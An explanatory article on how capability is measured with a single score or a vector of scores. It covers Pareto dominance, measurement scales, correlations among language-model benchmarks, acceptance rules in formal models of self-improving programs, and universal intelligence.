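# Scalar and multidimensional measures of capability, and when a system has improved

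## What it takes for one system to be better than another

A scalar measure of capability describes what a system can do with one number, such as an average test score or a chess rating, while a multidimensional measure uses a list of numbers, one for each task or ability. Psychologists use both to compare people, and artificial intelligence researchers use both to compare programs, including successive versions of the same program. Which measure is used determines which comparisons have an answer. This matters a good deal for the idea of a self-improving program, which produces its own successor by altering its code or training, because anyone who claims that such a program has improved needs a rule for telling better versions from worse ones.

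Suppose a tester scores a program from 0 to 100 on arithmetic, translation and programming. Its developers are considering replacing the current version, A, with B or C.

| Version | Arithmetic | Translation | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 65 | 50 | 74 |
| C | 72 | 58 | 61 |

Each row is a capability vector, a list of numbers that describe how well a system does, with one number per task or ability. (Other components are possible. In its XLand project, DeepMind compared agents by percentiles of their scores.) B is better than A at arithmetic and programming and equal to it at translation. B therefore Pareto-dominates A, which means that it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. C scores 12 points higher than A in arithmetic and 8 higher in translation, but 9 lower in programming. A and C are incomparable, since each is better than the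 other on some component.

### Orders and scores

A total order ranks every pair of systems, just as people can be ranked by height. Pareto dominance is only a partial order, because it leaves some pairs unranked. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025) illustrates the difference with cars. For a buyer who cares about price and speed, a BMW at 50,000 euros and 210 km/h dominates a Lincoln at 60,000 euros and 130 km/h. A VW Beetle at 3,000 euros and 120 km/h is incomparable with both. Incomparability is different from a tie, because if the Beetle tied with both the BMW and the Lincoln, those two would have to tie with each other, but the BMW dominates the Lincoln.

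The same buyer may also decide that length matters. The Lincoln is 8 metres long and the BMW 3.5, so the BMW no longer dominates it. Adding criteria can end dominance, but it cannot make an incomparable pair comparable, because each member still does better on at least one of the original criteria. So B dominates A only relative to a particular list of abilities, and adding one test on which B does worse would end the dominance.

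If a system counts as improved whenever it scores higher on most abilities, a series of improvements can leave it worse on all of them. C improves on A under this rule, since it scores higher on two abilities out of three. But suppose a program starts with scores of 60, 50 and 70, and successive revisions change them to 61, 51 and 65, then to 62, 46 and 66, then to 57, 47 and 67. Each version scores higher than its predecessor on two abilities out of three, yet the last is three points worse than the first on all of them.

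A scalar measure avoids that problem by turning each capability vector into one number, so any two systems can be ranked unless they tie. If the number rises whenever one component rises and the others stay the same, the measure agrees with dominance wherever dominance holds. For example, B matches A in translation but scores 65 rather than 60 in arithmetic and 74 rather than 70 in programming. Changing A's components to B's one at a time raises the number at each step, so B ends up with the higher number. The same argument works for any pair in which one system dominates the other. The most familiar such measure is a weighted average with positive weights.

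Whether A or C is the better program depends on how the three abilities are weighted. With equal weights, A averages 60 and C averages 63.7. With 60% of the weight on programming and 20% on each of the other two, the same test scores give A 64 and C 62.6. C's lead is 12 times the weight on arithmetic, plus 8 times the weight on translation, minus 9 times the weight on programming. C is therefore ahead whenever programming has less than 8/17 of the total weight (about 47%), and A is ahead whenever it has more than 12/21 (about 57%). Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining weight is divided between arithmetic and translation.

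Whenever two systems are incomparable, each leads on some ability, and putting nearly all the weight on an ability where one system leads makes that system the winner. One system dominates another exactly when it wins under every choice of positive weights.

### What the numbers allow one to claim

Saying how much a system improved, or how many times better it became, is a stronger claim than saying only that it improved, and it needs a better scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) sorted scales by how one can change the numbers while the scale still serves its purpose.

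On an ordinal scale, such as the one used for the hardness of minerals, only the order of the values has meaning, so any transformation that preserves the order gives an equally good scale. Such a scale can show that a new version of a system is better than the old one, but not by how much.

On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured, but the zero is a convention. Any value x can be replaced by ax + b, with a positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On such a scale, one can say that this year's revision gained twice as much as last year's, but not that the program is now twice as capable. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Saying "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale, such as length or counting, which has a true zero and allows only multiplication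 by a constant.

The type of scale a test score belongs to depends on what the score is used to measure. A count of correct answers lies on a ratio scale, so a program that solves 40 problems has solved twice as many as one that solves 20. But the same score may be only an ordinal measure of the ability behind the answers, since the additional 20 problems could be far harder than the first 20. Stevens described intelligence tests as "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". Item response theory is one way to attempt this approximation. It is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties jointly from right and wrong answers.

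Dominance depends only on the order of the scores within each ability. If B dominates A, it will still do so after the scores for each ability are rescaled separately in any way that preserves their order. An average also depends on the size of the differences, because it trades points on one ability against points on another. Suppose the tester replaces the programming test with one that has more questions at the level where A and C differ, so that C's score falls from 61 to 50 and A's rises from 70 to 75. The order on programming is unchanged, but with equal weights A now averages 61.7 and C 60, whereas C had the higher average before.

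Stevens thought averages of ordinal scores often led to fruitful results and did not want to outlaw them, but he warned that they go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Critics have disputed his classification ever since. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson objected that designers of statistical software were using it as a guide while ignoring both the old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Their objection is a reason not to let scale types dictate which statistics an analyst may compute, but it does not justify the average in the example, where the winning system depends on which of two reasonable programming tests the tester used.

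### How often dominance holds

People need to argue about weights because dominance leaves many comparisons unsettled. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest calculation of how often one system dominates another. Suppose two systems are drawn at random, there are no exact ties, and the k abilities are independent, so that a lead on one does not help predict who leads on another. A given system leads on any one ability with probability 1/2, and on all k with probability 2^(−k). Either system could be the one that leads on all k, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2 × 2^(−k), or 2^(1−k). This is 50% for two abilities, 25% for three, and about 0.2% for ten.

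With many objectives, dominance may rule out almost none of the candidates in a population. In randomly generated optimisation problems, Allmendinger and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of candidate solutions were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and over 99% with 20.

Abilities that tend to go together make dominance likelier. For two normally distributed abilities with correlation r, the probability is

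1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula follows from the differences between the two systems' scores on each ability. These differences are again normal with correlation r, and one system dominates when both have the same sign. We can plot the two differences as a point on a plane and transform the plane so that the cloud of possible points becomes circular. The points where both differences are positive then fill a wedge from the centre with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), and the points where both are negative fill an equal wedge opposite. The probability of dominance is the sum of the two angles divided by 2π. This is 50% at r = 0, where the abilities are independent, 67% at r = 0.5, and 100% at r = 1. At r = −1, every gain on one ability goes with a loss on the other, so dominance never occurs.

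With more abilities, the probability of dominance has a simple formula if every pair has correlation 1/2. Each difference is then the sum of a shared part and a separate part of equal variance. All k differences are positive when the shared part is the largest of k + 1 independent quantities drawn from the same distribution, which has probability 1/(k + 1). Either system can be the dominant one, so the probability of dominance is 2/(k + 1). This falls far more slowly than in the independent case, where each added ability halves the probability. The table below compares these two cases with a correlation of 0.8, which requires numerical integration.

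| Number of abilities | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 69% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 46% |
| 12 | 0.05% | 15% | 43% |

Scores on different tests tend to all correlate positively across a population, a pattern called the positive manifold. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Spearman reported this pattern among pupils' results in classics, French, English and mathematics, their ability to tell musical pitches apart and their musical talent. He attributed it to a common underlying function.

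Language models also show a strong positive manifold. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026 to compare 96 model configurations (each one model at one setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. If the scores were roughly normal and the correlations roughly equal, the last row of the table would apply, and one configuration would dominate the other in about 43% of random pairs of configurations, compared with one pair in 2,048 if the abilities were independent. The positive manifold therefore makes dominance common enough to be useful, though it would still leave more than half of the pairs unranked.

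That figure comes from a mixed population, and part of the correlation is due to progress over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. For 19 models and five benchmarks, he removed the trend in release date from each benchmark's scores, and the mean correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Every pair of benchmarks remained positively correlated, so progress over time doesn't fully explain the manifold.

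Two adjacent versions of a system are harder to rank by dominance than two models drawn at random, because adjacent versions tend to be of similar overall standard. If two different vectors have the same weighted average, neither can dominate the other, since the dominating one would have a higher average. Ranking a revision also depends on whether the changes it brings to different abilities go together. A change that helps with arithmetic may or may not help with programming, and a developer cannot tell which from a correlation across finished models.

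Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the component that the five benchmarks share. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Much of this comes from the subtraction itself and is not evidence of trade-offs. When five tests contribute about equally to the shared component, as these did, the remainders of each model's scores must sum to roughly zero, which alone pushes the mean correlation to about −1/4. The pattern of the pairs is better evidence of specialisation than the mean. Scores on school-level arithmetic problems and code writing were still positively correlated after the subtraction, as were scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

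### The case for the vector, and a reply

The argument for keeping the whole vector starts with pairs of systems that dominance does not rank. Reporting only that C improved on A by 3.7 points hides a 9-point loss in programming, which a user who relied on the program for that purpose would want to know about. The weights behind such a figure are also hard to justify. Chen and Liu (2021) faced this problem in *Pareto Monte Carlo Tree Search for Multi-Objective Informative Planning*, which deals with robots that survey lakes and seabeds. It is hard to quantify how much exploring unknown water matters relative to revisiting places of known interest. They argue that it is often easier to look at a set of undominated plans and pick one.

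Some evidence suggests that the discarded detail carries information. Zhu tried to predict models' scores on four benchmarks of paid professional and agentic work, each from the other eleven benchmarks. A single average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variance, and a three-number summary accounted for 81%. The gain is small, and it reversed when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. One number therefore captures most of the variation but probably misses some of it. Krakauer goes further and proposes that researchers discuss the dimensions of intelligence instead of its general level. He reports that the leading component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group has only four models, too few to establish the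 claim, and he treats the result as provisional.

The first reply to the vector view is that, in practice, people have to choose. Zhu notes that leaderboard rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise. A company that can run only one program has to pick one, even if the candidates are incomparable. Emmerich and Deutz make the same point about optimisation in general, writing that once the undominated options are known, "a final decision has to be made". Anyone who picks C over A has in effect given programming a weight below some threshold, even if they never wrote one down. On this view, the honest course is to state the weights.

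The reply is right that a choice commits the chooser to some trade-off, but it doesn't require a full set of weights. A buyer who knows only that programming should count for less than 47% of the total can choose C without deciding anything else. The trade-off also doesn't have to be a weighted average. If three systems score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45) on two abilities, the balanced one is undominated, but no weighted average ranks it first, because one of the specialists always averages at least 50. Someone who needs both abilities may still sensibly choose the balanced system, for example by picking the system whose weaker score is highest.

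The weights also depend on who is choosing. A translation agency can prefer C and a software firm A on the same test results, and neither is mistaken. A program that revises itself has to make this kind of choice every time it accepts or rejects a change, so its designers must either specify the trade-off in advance or have it accept only changes that dominate the current version.

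## Formal models of self-improvement that rank programs by one score

Mathematical models of self-revising programs usually give every version a single score, which settles in advance how to trade off one ability against another. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) contains a small, explicit example. In recursive self-improvement, a program creates a successor that is better at creating successors, so each improvement helps with the next.

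### Wang's model

The model consists of a finite set of programs, each with a score, and lower scores are better. Each program generates other programs at random with fixed probabilities. At every step, the current program generates a candidate. If the candidate has a lower score, it replaces the current program. Otherwise, the current program generates another candidate.

Wang explicitly assumes a total order over the programs. On a finite set this is equivalent to a score, because a program's place in the ranking can serve as its score. Every replacement moves up the ranking, so the process never returns to an earlier program, and n programs allow at most n − 1 replacements.

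Wang's example has four programs. The table gives the probability with which each one generates the others, and the last column gives the score.

| Current program | Generates p1 | Generates p2 | Generates p3 | Generates p4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| p2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.33 |
| p3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.67 |
| p4 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.06 |

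Suppose the system starts with p3. If p3 generates p4, the system keeps p3 because p4 has a worse score. If p3 then generates p2, p2 replaces it and will eventually generate p1. No program has a better score than p1, so the process ends there.

The score is the expected number of steps to reach a target program, here p1. That number depends on which replacements the system accepts, which in turn depends on the score. Wang calls a score consistent if it ranks the programs in the same order as the expected numbers of steps that result from using it. He constructs such a score by starting from the target, which gets 0, and working outwards. Of the other programs, p2 is the quickest to reach the target directly, with a probability of 3/4 per step and so an expected 4/3 steps. p3 can reach the target directly or through p2. It moves to p1 or p2 with probability 1/4 each, so it takes two steps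 on average to leave p3, and half the time the system then needs another 4/3 steps from p2. The total is 8/3, compared with 4 if p3 could only move directly to the target. p4 can only reach the target through p2, which takes about 3.06 steps.

An incorrect ranking slows the process. If p3 and p4 swapped places in the ranking, p3 would accept p4 as a replacement, and the expected number of steps from p3 would rise from 2.67 to 2.80.

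This order ranks programs only by their ability to lead to better programs. A program could rank second while being useless for arithmetic or translation, as long as it tends to write the target program. Wang notes that the measure of how good a program is can differ from the score.

The search is fast when the score is consistent. Wang simulated sets of up to 2^20 programs, or about a million. The starting program picked candidates uniformly from the whole set, while every other program picked from its own random subset of 10 to 100. The expected number of steps to the target grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, and a linear fit explained 98% of the variance. For the largest set, uniform guessing alone would take about a million tries on average. All 100 runs on a set of that size reached the target.

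However, Wang computed the scores beforehand, which he acknowledges took longer than finding the best program by checking every one. The simulations therefore show that a good ranking makes self-improvement fast, but not that anyone can obtain such a ranking quickly. He suggests grading programs on design tasks as a substitute, but leaves open how the process would behave with a score that is biased, noisy or inconsistent.

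### The Gödel machine's utility function

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already proposed a self-improving program that uses one number in a similar way. A Gödel machine has a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. Part of the machine searches for proofs about its own code. It rewrites itself when it has proved that switching to the new code now has higher utility than continuing with the old code. Continuing would include searching for still better rewrites, so the proof also covers the alternatives that the machine might find later. (In a relaxed version, the machine only has to prove that the switch will not make things worse.)

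The utility function serves the same purpose as Wang's score, since it combines success at tasks with the value of any later rewrites. The machine only has to prove which of the two utilities is higher, not calculate them. But the rewards need more than an ordinal scale, because the machine adds them up. Doubling the reward for one kind of success could change which rewrites the machine accepts, so whoever sets the rewards also chooses how much weight each kind of success gets.

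Every version has a utility, but the machine cannot compare every pair of versions. Schmidhuber points out that it must ignore any improvement it cannot prove to be one. It then keeps its old code, even if the new code has higher utility.

More practical systems replace the proofs with tests. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit code. The agents modify their own code, and the system rates them on coding benchmarks, on the grounds that self-modification is a coding task. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's own benchmark score does not reliably predict how well its descendants will do. They therefore rate an agent by the share of tests that it and all its descendants together pass. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, their system found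 a better agent than earlier methods did and used 2.38 times less processor time.

That result supports the distinction between a program that does tasks well and one that leads to programs that do them well. Weights are still needed, though, because Wang and colleagues define the final agent's utility as its average success over all the test tasks.

### Accepting revisions without a total order

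A program with a capability vector but no single score could use either of two natural rules to decide whether to accept a successor it generates. A strict rule accepts the successor only if it dominates the current version. A lenient rule accepts it unless the current version dominates it. The two rules would always agree under a total order with no ties, but under a partial order they disagree about every incomparable pair.

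Under the strict rule, no ability ever gets worse, and the latest version dominates every earlier one. But the process can stop early. In Wang's example, p4 can generate only p2 and itself. If p2 were better than p4 on one ability and worse on another, the strict rule would reject p2 every time, and p4 would never reach the target, which it would otherwise reach in about three steps.

Such rejections become more common as the number of abilities grows, just as dominance between randomly chosen systems becomes rarer. If a revision is equally likely to raise or lower each of ten independent abilities, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of raising all ten.

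The lenient rule keeps the process going, but it can make the program worse. Suppose a program scores (3, 3) on two abilities and generates a successor that scores (4, 1). The rule accepts the successor because it is better on the first ability. The next candidate scores (2, 2), and the rule accepts it too because it is better than (4, 1) on the second ability. The program is now worse on both abilities than it was at the start. If it then generates a version that scores (3, 3), that version dominates the current one, so the rule accepts it, and after three revisions the program has the same scores it started with.

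In this way, a program can reach any version that is worse than the current one on both abilities, however much worse, in two accepted steps. This only requires an intermediate version that is better than the current one on the first ability and worse than the final one on the second.

A program can avoid this by storing its earlier versions and rejecting any candidate that one of them dominates. It would reject (2, 2) because of (3, 3). However, it could still go from (3, 3) to (4, 1) and then to (5, 0), losing the second ability entirely without accepting a dominated version. Preventing that requires a minimum level for each ability or some other rule for how much loss is acceptable.

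A fixed weighted average with positive weights also rules out the sequence from (3, 3) to (4, 1) to (2, 2), because the average would have to rise at each step, but it is lower at (2, 2) than at (3, 3). With equal weights, the program rejects (4, 1). With three quarters of the weight on the first ability, it accepts (4, 1), which raises the average from 3 to 3.25, but then rejects (2, 2).

### Pareto traps

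Truong and Truong (2026), in *Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization*, study what happens to an agent that refuses temporary losses. They apply Pareto dominance to whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions), comparing their accumulated costs. A Pareto trap is a set of trajectories on which no small change is an improvement, although better trajectories exist elsewhere. The agent can reach those only by accepting a temporary increase in some cost.

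For example, suppose a program at (3, 3) can reach (6, 6) only by way of (5, 2). The strict rule rejects (5, 2), so the program stays at (3, 3). An equally weighted average would rise from 3 to 3.5 and then to 6, so a program using that average would reach (6, 6). Programs that maximise a single score can also get stuck if every available change lowers that score. But under the strict rule, a loss on one ability blocks a change, however large the gains on the others.

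Truong and Truong illustrate the idea with a simulated agent that moves through states of increasing complexity. The agent faces two costs, immediate effort and the opportunity lost by not reaching more complex states. Agents that rejected any temporary increase in cost stayed in the simple states, while agents that allowed such increases went further. This result follows almost directly from the design of the costs and agents. The simulation shows that traps are possible but gives no evidence of how often real systems fall into them.

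Truong and Truong also define a "dynamic intelligence ceiling", the highest intelligence an agent can attain while it remains in a trap. Dominance alone can show that an agent is in a trap, but calculating the ceiling requires a function that turns the list of costs into one number, and the result depends on the function chosen.

Wang's score avoids traps because it measures the expected number of steps to the target. If (5, 2) is a step closer to the target than (3, 3), it gets a better score despite the loss on the second ability. Rating agents by their descendants has a similar effect. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a system that uses this rating to credit changes that do not immediately raise benchmark scores.

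Another approach is to keep many versions instead of replacing the current one. The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* keeps an archive of agents and can branch from any of them, so a temporary loss in one line does not erase gains in another. To enter the archive, an agent must run and still be able to edit code. The system therefore requires a minimum level of the ability it needs to keep modifying itself, but allows other abilities to decline.

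### Comparing performance across work budgets

A program's performance also depends on how much computation it can use. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines a system's grasp as the levels of performance it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed amount of outside information, such as hints. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can reach every level the second can, with no more work.

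Suppose one chess program needs 1 unit of computation to play at master level and 100 to play at grandmaster level, while another needs 5 and 40. The first is better when computation is scarce, but the second needs less to reach grandmaster level, so their curves of performance against computation cross and neither program dominates. Grasp dominance is Pareto dominance with one component for each level of performance, so one program's dominance over another can end when we add a higher level to the comparison, just as it can when we add a test.

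Sunehag applies the same idea to producing a better system. The recursive gain is positive if the old system helps to build a new one that then needs less work for a comparable improvement of its own, or that improves by more when given the same resources. The evaluator judges each improvement relative to the system that made it, because a successor could reach a fixed standard more easily just by starting closer to it, even if further improvements were no easier to make.

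Sunehag's example is a program that searches a catalogue of the 16 four-bit words, listed in arbitrary order. To find 0000, it divides the entries into two groups by their first bit, then divides the group beginning with 0 by the second bit, and so on. It keeps all the groups, so when it next looks for 1000, it can start with the entries that begin with 1. Each of four rounds makes two more words findable within a fixed amount of work, and the rounds take 735, 598, 525 and 484 instructions. Undoing the first division made in a round makes the next round take as many instructions as that round did.

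Each division makes some words easier to find and leaves the others unaffected, so each version is clearly an improvement: it dominates the last on the search tasks. It is also easy to tell when two improvements are comparable, since each adds two words. If a program's test score rises from 60 to 65 and then from 65 to 70, calling the two gains comparable would require something like an interval scale. Sunehag leaves that judgement to the evaluator.

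When the curves cross, neither version dominates the other, but the successor can still meet the definition of recursive gain, which requires it to use less computation for only one size of improvement. Suppose the current version needs 10 hours of computation for a small improvement and 40 for a large one, while its successor needs 6 and 60. The successor counts as a gain because it needs less computation for small improvements. If the order were reversed, the change would also count as a gain, because the later version would need less computation for large improvements. To prevent each version from counting as more efficient than the other, the evaluator has to fix the size of improvement in advance or require less computation at every size.

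The type of work can also matter. A new version may need fewer hours from human researchers but more computation than the old one to make the same improvement. Sunehag counts the two separately, so neither version ranks above the other unless someone specifies how much computation is equivalent to an hour of human work.

### An index with several axes

In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) proposes an index that keeps separate scores for families of tasks such as reasoning, memory and tool use. The score for each family is the system's worst result on any set of tests in that family. A system reaches a level if it meets a threshold in every family and still does so when the tests change somewhat.

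These levels turn the vector into a ranking by using thresholds instead of weights. The three versions in the earlier example scored (60, 50, 70), (65, 50, 74) and (72, 58, 61) on arithmetic, translation and programming. If the threshold is 55 for each ability, only C reaches the level, because A and B fail on translation. If the thresholds are 50, 50 and 65, A and B reach it and C does not. In both cases A and B are at the same level, although B dominates A. A dominating version can never be at a lower level, but an improvement that crosses no threshold doesn't raise the level.

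Chojecki measures self-improvement differently, by the rate at which one score on a fixed set of tests changes over time. He shows that this rate is positive under certain conditions, chiefly that the updates approximately follow the gradient of the score (the direction in which small changes to the system's parameters raise it fastest) and are not too noisy. The result therefore concerns only the score that the updates are designed to raise.

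What happens to another score depends on its own gradient. For small steps, the change in a second score G caused by following the gradient of F is approximately

η ∇F · ∇G,

where η is the step size. If the angle between the two gradients is more than 90 degrees, raising F lowers G. A system can thus have a positive rate of improvement on one set of tests while getting worse on another. For the highest level of his scale, Chojecki requires sustained improvement across diverse sets of tests. If that means every score must rise, each version has to dominate the last, and progress stops when no available change raises them all.

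### Whether self-improvement needs a single variable

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine more intelligent than humans could improve its own intelligence, and with it its ability to make further improvements. Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence*, objects that this argument switches between two meanings of intelligence. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, the claim that such a machine would be better than humans at building AI treats intelligence as a wide range of cognitive abilities. The claim that its intelligence would then grow exponentially treats intelligence as one quantity, whose growth rate is proportional to its current level. If intelligence is really many abilities, some of which may interfere with each other, there may be no single quantity to raise. And if it is one quantity like IQ, a machine could have a great deal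 of it and still be bad at building AI. (Universal intelligence, which sums performance over many environments, is one attempt to define such a quantity.)

A commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* replied that the single quantity is a red herring, since an AI could make progress on several variables at once. The mathematics supports this up to a point. Let x and y be two abilities, measured from some baseline, each of which helps to improve the other:

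dx/dt = ay and dy/dt = bx,

with a and b positive. Neither ability improves itself, but both eventually grow exponentially at the rate √(ab). Exponential growth therefore doesn't require a single variable. It does depend on how the abilities affect each other. If gains in x reduce y, so that b is negative, the same equations produce oscillation instead of growth. Fodor's point that abilities may interfere is therefore more damaging than his point that there are many of them. Such interference does occur, since language models can lose some abilities when they train on their own output.

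Another reply is that programs need to be ranked only by their ability to improve programs. Wang's model shows that this is coherent, because it ranks programs by their expected number of steps to the target, however much they differ in other ways. The Huxley-Gödel Machine provides some evidence that such a ranking can be estimated and is useful, at least for coding agents.

But the ranking depends on the target. Suppose one program would take an expected 2 steps to produce an excellent translator and 9 to produce an excellent theorem prover, while another would take 5 and 4. They are incomparable as improvers. Wang assumes a single target and says that this loses no generality, which is true if reaching any one of several acceptable programs is enough, but not if the developers want progress towards several goals and care how it is divided. The reply therefore succeeds when the goal is fixed,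 but otherwise the ability to improve programs is a vector.

If one system is better than another at literally every cognitive task, it must also be better at improving programs, because that is a cognitive task. This argument needs no common scale for the different abilities. It supports the first step of Bostrom's argument, in which a machine that surpasses humans at everything also surpasses them at building AI.

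A machine may be a better AI designer than any human and still produce only successors that are better than itself at some tasks and worse at others. Even a successor that dominates it might be better only at translation, which would make the next improvement no easier. For self-improvement to continue, some successor has to be strictly better at improving programs, as does one of its own successors, and so on. Dominance also doesn't measure the size of these gains, so they might not grow exponentially and could even shrink towards zero.

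## Universal intelligence: summing over environments, or letting them vote

Whether one program dominates another depends on which tests the evaluator includes. The evaluator can avoid this choice by including every test that a computer could run. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) did this and combined the results into a single number, which they proposed as a definition of machine intelligence.

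### A weighted sum over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter describe a test as an exchange in which an agent chooses actions and an environment returns an observation and a numerical reward after each one. For example, an environment might toss two fair coins at every step and reward the agent for guessing the number of heads. If a correct nth guess earns 2^(−n), an agent that always guesses one head has an expected total reward of 1/2, and an agent that always guesses two heads has an expected total reward of 1/4.

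The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. This set contains all environments whose behaviour, or whose probabilities if they are random, a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a fixed reference computer. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight.

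An agent's expected rewards thus form a capability vector with infinitely many components, and universal intelligence is a weighted sum of them. The weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter base theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An environment that rewards the answer 10 has a shorter program than one that rewards 58, so it counts for more. (Complexity is not the same as difficulty, on which Hernández-Orallo bases his measures. An environment with a very long program is still easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.)

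The sum can rank two agents even when neither dominates the other. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn high rewards in an environment of chess games but very little in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards after which observations. Deep Blue is better at chess, so the learner doesn't dominate it. But the learner can exploit basic regularities in many environments, including very simple ones with large weights, so its universal intelligence is higher.

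As with any positively weighted average, an agent that dominates another has a higher sum, but an agent with a higher sum doesn't necessarily dominate. Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent with expected rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 would score 0.4875, while one with 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8 would score 0.45. The first agent scores higher although it does much worse in two of the three environments.

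The weights depend on the choice of reference computer. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any computable agent, some choice of reference computer gives the agent a score arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

Even with a fixed reference computer, nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating universal intelligence by testing agents in randomly generated environments. So whether a revision raised a program's universal intelligence has a definite answer in principle, but testers can only estimate it.

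### Dominance over all environments

It would be convenient to compare agents by dominance, which needs no weights. An agent that no other agent dominates is called Pareto optimal. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises universal intelligence, is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent, including one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality there does not count in AIXI's favour.

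To see why, take two agents, A and B, that don't always behave alike, and consider the first step at which they differ. Say this is step 100, when A goes left and B goes right after identical observations and rewards. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces the first 99 observations and rewards, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that goes left and nothing to an agent that goes right. (Later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite.) A earns more than B in this environment, so B doesn't dominate A. Swapping left and right produces an environment in which B earns more, so A doesn't dominate B either. Both environments are computable because a program for either one only has to store a finite history and one action.

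If two agents behave differently, therefore, neither dominates the other over all computable environments. A self-revising program that accepted only dominating successors would reject every change in behaviour, however useful. It also could not count a successor as better for making the same decisions with less computation, because Legg and Hutter deliberately leave the amount of computation an agent uses out of their definition.

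These environments might seem contrived. Legg and Hutter describe a similar one, in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. By the 13th round an intelligent player will have learnt to say yes, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed, given what the agent knows, rather than succeeding in every case. Their weights reflect this, because adding an arbitrary exception in round 13 generally makes the game's program longer, which lowers the game's weight.

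Under dominance, an unusual environment can block a comparison as easily as an ordinary one. Excluding complicated environments doesn't solve the problem because, as Leike and Hutter point out, the environment in their proof needs only finitely many internal states. An evaluator could instead exclude environments that reward strange behaviour, but would then have to decide which behaviour is strange. Dominance is useful only once someone has chosen a restricted set of environments.

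Another option is to tolerate small losses. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes Pareto optimality as only a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and notes that a large gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few. But deciding which losses to accept requires weights, and the agent that does best under Legg and Hutter's weights has, by definition, the highest universal intelligence.

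### Environments as voters

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proposed comparing agents by an election. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same, and a voting rule decides which agent is more intelligent. The size of an agent's lead doesn't affect the vote. Alexander defends this by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that all rewards are multiplied by 10,000, so the size of a lead is arbitrary.

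Majority voting is the obvious rule, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose that three environments rank agents P, Q and R as follows.

| Environment | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P |
| 3 | R | P | Q |

P beats Q in environments 1 and 3, Q beats R in 1 and 2, and R beats P in 2 and 3. If a self-revising program accepted every change that a majority of environments favoured, it could go from P to R, then to Q, and then back to P. (Similar cycles can occur among players who compete directly against each other.)

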